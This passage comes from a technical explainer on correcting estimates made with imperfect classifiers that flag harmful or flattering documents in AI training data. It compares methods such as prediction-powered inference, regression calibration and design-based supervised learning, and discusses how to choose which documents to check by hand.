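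Ignoring the probe and counting the harmful documents among the 300 hand-checked ones would give a better estimate, with a margin of about ±1.6 points. Lee and colleagues worked out that the correction beats hand labels alone only if the classifier is accurate enough, and that the accuracy needed depends on the share being estimated. None of the seven language-model judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers.

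Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, skips the error rates. It subtracts the average error in the checked sample from the average prediction. In the example, the flags overstate the share by 4.7 points on average, and 6.7 − 4.7 = 2. A tuned version gives the probe less weight:

estimate = harmful share in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the collection − flagged share in the sample)

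If the sample happens to contain too many flagged documents, it probably also contains too many harmful ones, and λ sets how much to adjust for that. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and the best value here is 0.27.

| Method, with 300 random documents checked | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction from error rates | ±2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.5 points |
| Hand labels alone | ±1.6 points |
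| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 points |

These margins come from large-sample formulas, so they are rough for a sample that would contain only about six harmful documents. The order of the three corrections by precision agrees with a proof in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that the error-rate correction is the least precise and the tuned method the most. The paper also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with 41 to 49 hand labels per comparison. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, and the error-rate correction's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide. By the usual formula, the hand labels alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the LLM judges seem to have added no precision.

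Lee and colleagues showed that the error-rate correction stays unbiased when harmful documents are more common in the collection than in the checked sample, as long as the probe's recall and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in this case. With the error-rate correction, developers could therefore reuse error rates from an earlier audit if they have reason to think the probe's recall and specificity are the same on the new documents.

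The correction fails when the classifier detects very little. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. With a recall of 20% and a specificity of 95%, the denominator is 0.20 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.15, and dividing by it makes any error in the numerator almost seven times as large. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge with roughly 20% recall flagged nothing in one batch, leaving nothing to correct.

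A corrected share should reflect the uncertainty in the error rates used to correct it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a classifier run on 65,704 pairs. In 164 checked pairs, the classifier was right about 61 of 70 positives and 91 of 94 negatives. The study redrew both the data and the error rates 10,000 times and recalculated the share each time. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from below 1% to about 9%, and this uncertainty matters much more for a rare category than for a common one. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the same kind of calculation gave a range of −0.146 to +0.197 for the difference between two test conditions, so it was unclear which was higher.

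### Correcting an estimated effect

Regression calibration uses the checked documents to convert the probe's output into an estimate of the true label:

1. In the checked sample, estimate how likely a document is to contain the concept, given its flag. In the running example, this is 27% for flagged documents and 0.2% for unflagged ones.
2. Replace every document's flag with that probability.
3. Regress the change in behaviour on the probabilities.

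Using the probabilities amounts to dividing the attenuated estimate of 0.13 by the difference between the two probabilities, 0.27, which restores the true effect of 0.5. The same steps work for continuous scores because the checked sample shows how much the true amount rises with the score. They also correct compressed scores, which make an effect look too large.

The precision of the correction depends heavily on which documents are checked. A random sample of 300 would include only about 20 flagged documents, so the 27% estimate would have a margin of error of about ±19 points, and the corrected effect could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8. Checking 300 flagged documents instead would narrow that range to 0.42–0.61, if harmful documents are rare among the unflagged ones.

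*Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) extends this kind of correction to several categories. In the earlier example, a fifth of the documents labelled mildly harmful were severely harmful, so the estimated effect of mildly harmful documents was 0.26 instead of 0.1. If the effect of severely harmful documents is 0.9, the corrected estimate is (0.26 − 0.2 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.1.

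Regression calibration assumes that the error isn't differential. When it is, the correction can make the estimate worse. In the example where the flattery probe wrongly flagged essays that criticise flattery, the estimated effect was −0.013 and the true effect was +0.51. The correction divides the estimate by 0.27, which gives about −0.05. This still has the wrong sign and is further from the true effect.

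### Modelling the errors

Maximum likelihood can allow for differential error. For an unchecked document, the true label x could be 0 or 1, so the method adds up both possibilities:

P(W, Y) = Σₓ P(x) · P(Y | x) · P(W | x, Y)

W is the flag and Y is the change in behaviour. The first factor is how common the concept is, the second contains the effect researchers want to estimate, and the third describes the probe's errors. For a checked document, only the term for its true label counts. The method then finds the values that make all the observed data most probable. Because the third factor includes Y, the method allows the probe to make different mistakes on documents with different effects.

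Multiple imputation treats the unknown labels as missing data. It predicts each label from the flag, the outcome and any other variables, fills in a random draw from that prediction, and runs the regression. It repeats this many times and pools the results. It too can handle differential error if the prediction uses the outcome.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared these methods on simulated datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 items, with 100 to 400 hand labels.

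| Role of the label and type of error | Classifier accuracy | No correction | Regression calibration | Multiple imputation | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, not differential | 72% | Far too small | Works | Works, less precise | Works |
| Cause, differential | 74% | Wrong sign | Fails | Works, less precise | Works |
| Outcome, random errors | 72% | Biased | Not tested | Fails | Works |
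| Outcome, errors related to a cause | 73% | Badly biased | Not tested | Fails | Works |

Regression calibration was nearly as bad as no correction when there were few hand labels and the error was differential. Maximum likelihood was the only correction method that worked in all four cases, but it depends on an accurate description of the errors, which developers auditing a real probe don't know in advance. In the last case, maximum likelihood was much better than using the hand labels alone only when the dataset was large. Estimates from the hand labels alone were right on average in all four cases.

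TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend testing for differential error before choosing a method. Error is differential if the flag is related to the outcome among checked documents with the same true label. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. On 448,000 news comments, a widely used toxicity classifier was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. In a regression on its labels, toxic comments received slightly fewer likes, but this relationship disappeared with human labels.

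### Corrections that don't depend on the errors

Design-based supervised learning avoids describing the errors at all. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It requires only that researchers choose the documents to check at random, with probabilities that they know and that are never zero. Each document gets a substitute label:

g + (R/k) × (true label − g)

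where g is a predicted label between 0 and 1, k is the probability of checking the document, and R is 1 if researchers checked it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose g is 0.3 and k is 0.1. An unchecked document gets 0.3. A checked one gets 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3 if it is harmful and 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.7 if it is harmless. The checked values fall well outside the range from 0 to 1, but averaging over whether the document is checked gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1 for a harmful document and 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.7 = 0 for a harmless one. This holds for any value of g, so a bad probe makes the result less precise but not biased, even if its errors are differential.

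The substitute labels can be used as the outcome in a regression. Using them as a cause would bring back attenuation, because each one is the true label plus noise. Egami and Shin describe a version of the method for causes, which corrects the regression's equations instead of the labels. It calculates every document's contribution using the predicted label. For the checked documents, it then adds the weighted change in contribution from using the true label instead. In the flattery example, this would give +0.51 on average.

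In tests, the method removed the bias but added only modest precision. Egami and colleagues estimated the share of misinformation in 500 texts using 100 hand labels. The estimate from a language model's labels alone was off by 9.0 percentage points. The corrected estimate had no measurable bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone, an improvement equivalent to adding about 35 hand labels. On a toxicity dataset where the model's labels were only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points for the corrected estimate and 5.0 for the hand labels alone.

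*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on regressions in four datasets. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. With more labels, design-based supervised learning usually had the smaller error, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find the reason. Prediction-powered inference reduced error less but more consistently. The label was the outcome in all these regressions, and nobody seems to have tested either method on a probe that selects training data.

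### Choosing which documents to check

Documents can have different probabilities of being checked, as long as those probabilities are known. Developers can check more documents where the probe's answer is doubtful, then weight each checked document by the number of documents it represents. The table applies this method to the running example, with 1,000 checks and an assumed spread of the 2,000 harmful documents.

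| Group | Documents | Harmful | Checked | Harmful ones expected in the sample | Each represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, high scores | 3,700 | 1,650 | 200 | 89 | 18.5 |
| Flagged, near the cut-off | 3,000 | 150 | 200 | 10 | 15 |
| Unflagged, near the cut-off | 5,000 | 150 | 300 | 9 | 17 |
| Other unflagged | 88,300 | 50 | 300 | 0.2 | 294 |

The standard error of the estimated number of harmful documents is about 190, compared with about 440 for 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection.

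The sample can also help decide which flagged groups to remove. Suppose a group should be removed when more than 10% of it contains the concept, as in the earlier example. Checking 200 items from each group would give an estimate of about 45% for the high-scoring group (95% interval 38% to 52%) and about 5% for the group near the cut-off (95% interval 2% to 9%). Both intervals exclude 10%, so these checks are enough to justify deleting the first group and keeping the second. Deciding about a group takes far fewer checks than measuring a rare concept across the whole collection.

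A small sample is least reliable for estimating how many harmful documents the probe missed far from the cut-off. Most samples of 300 from the last group would contain no harmful documents, but finding none is compatible with a rate of up to 1%, or nearly 900 missed documents. If the sample does contain one, that document adds 294 to the estimated total. Developers can divide this group further, for example with a text search or another classifier, and check more of the documents that look suspicious.

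Differential error is also hardest to detect among misses. To test for it, developers need both the true label and the measured training effect of each checked document. The sample above would contain about 300 wrongly flagged documents, enough to notice that they reduce flattery, but only about nine missed ones, too few to tell whether they are unusually harmful. In Farahat's study of job advertisements, misses caused most of the bias.

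Error rates should be measured separately for each data source. Suppose the probe wrongly flags 12% of harmless forum posts and 2% of harmless reference texts. In a collection with 30% forum posts, the average false positive rate is 5%. In another with 60%, it is 8%, and the probe flags 9.6% of the documents even though only 2% are harmful. Correcting that figure with the first collection's 5% rate would give an estimate of 5.5% harmful. Checking more documents from the first collection wouldn't reduce this error, but correcting each source with its own rate would.

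### When the checkers disagree

When a concept is rare, even careful readers make enough mistakes to distort estimates of how common it is. If they wrongly label 1% of harmless documents as harmful, a collection with 2% harmful documents appears to have about 3%. All the corrections contain that error because they are calculated as if the checked labels were true. Using a language model as the checker causes the same problem on a larger scale if it makes some of the same mistakes as the probe.

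Reasonable people can differ on whether warm praise is flattery, so some disagreements aren't mistakes. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) define the true label as the one a fixed procedure would assign, such as a ruling by an expert who follows written guidelines. Two people label a random sample of the documents, and the expert rules on a random part of that sample. The expert checks a larger share of the documents they disagreed on, but also some they agreed on, because both may be wrong in the same way. One correction adjusts the two people's labels to match the expert's, and a second adjusts the automatic scores to match the corrected labels.

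In tests, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's rulings alone, when the two people's labels were informative. The simulated samples were fairly large, with people labelling about 5,000 of 50,000 items and the expert ruling on 500 to 1,250. The corrected figure also depends on the guidelines. If they count ordinary politeness as flattery, the method will accurately estimate how common the two are together.

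### What a checked label leaves out

A correct label shows that a document contains the concept, not that the document changed the model. The same label was correct for all of Paulo and colleagues' examples of bad career advice, but their effects differed widely.

Hand-checking a sample can correct the average effect for errors in the labels, but not for errors in how the effect is measured. Suppose developers measure each document's effect as the change after one training step, and the effect over a full training run is only half as large. The corrected estimate will then be twice the true effect, however many documents people read. Deleting the documents and retraining measures the full effect directly, but only for the whole set, not for each document.
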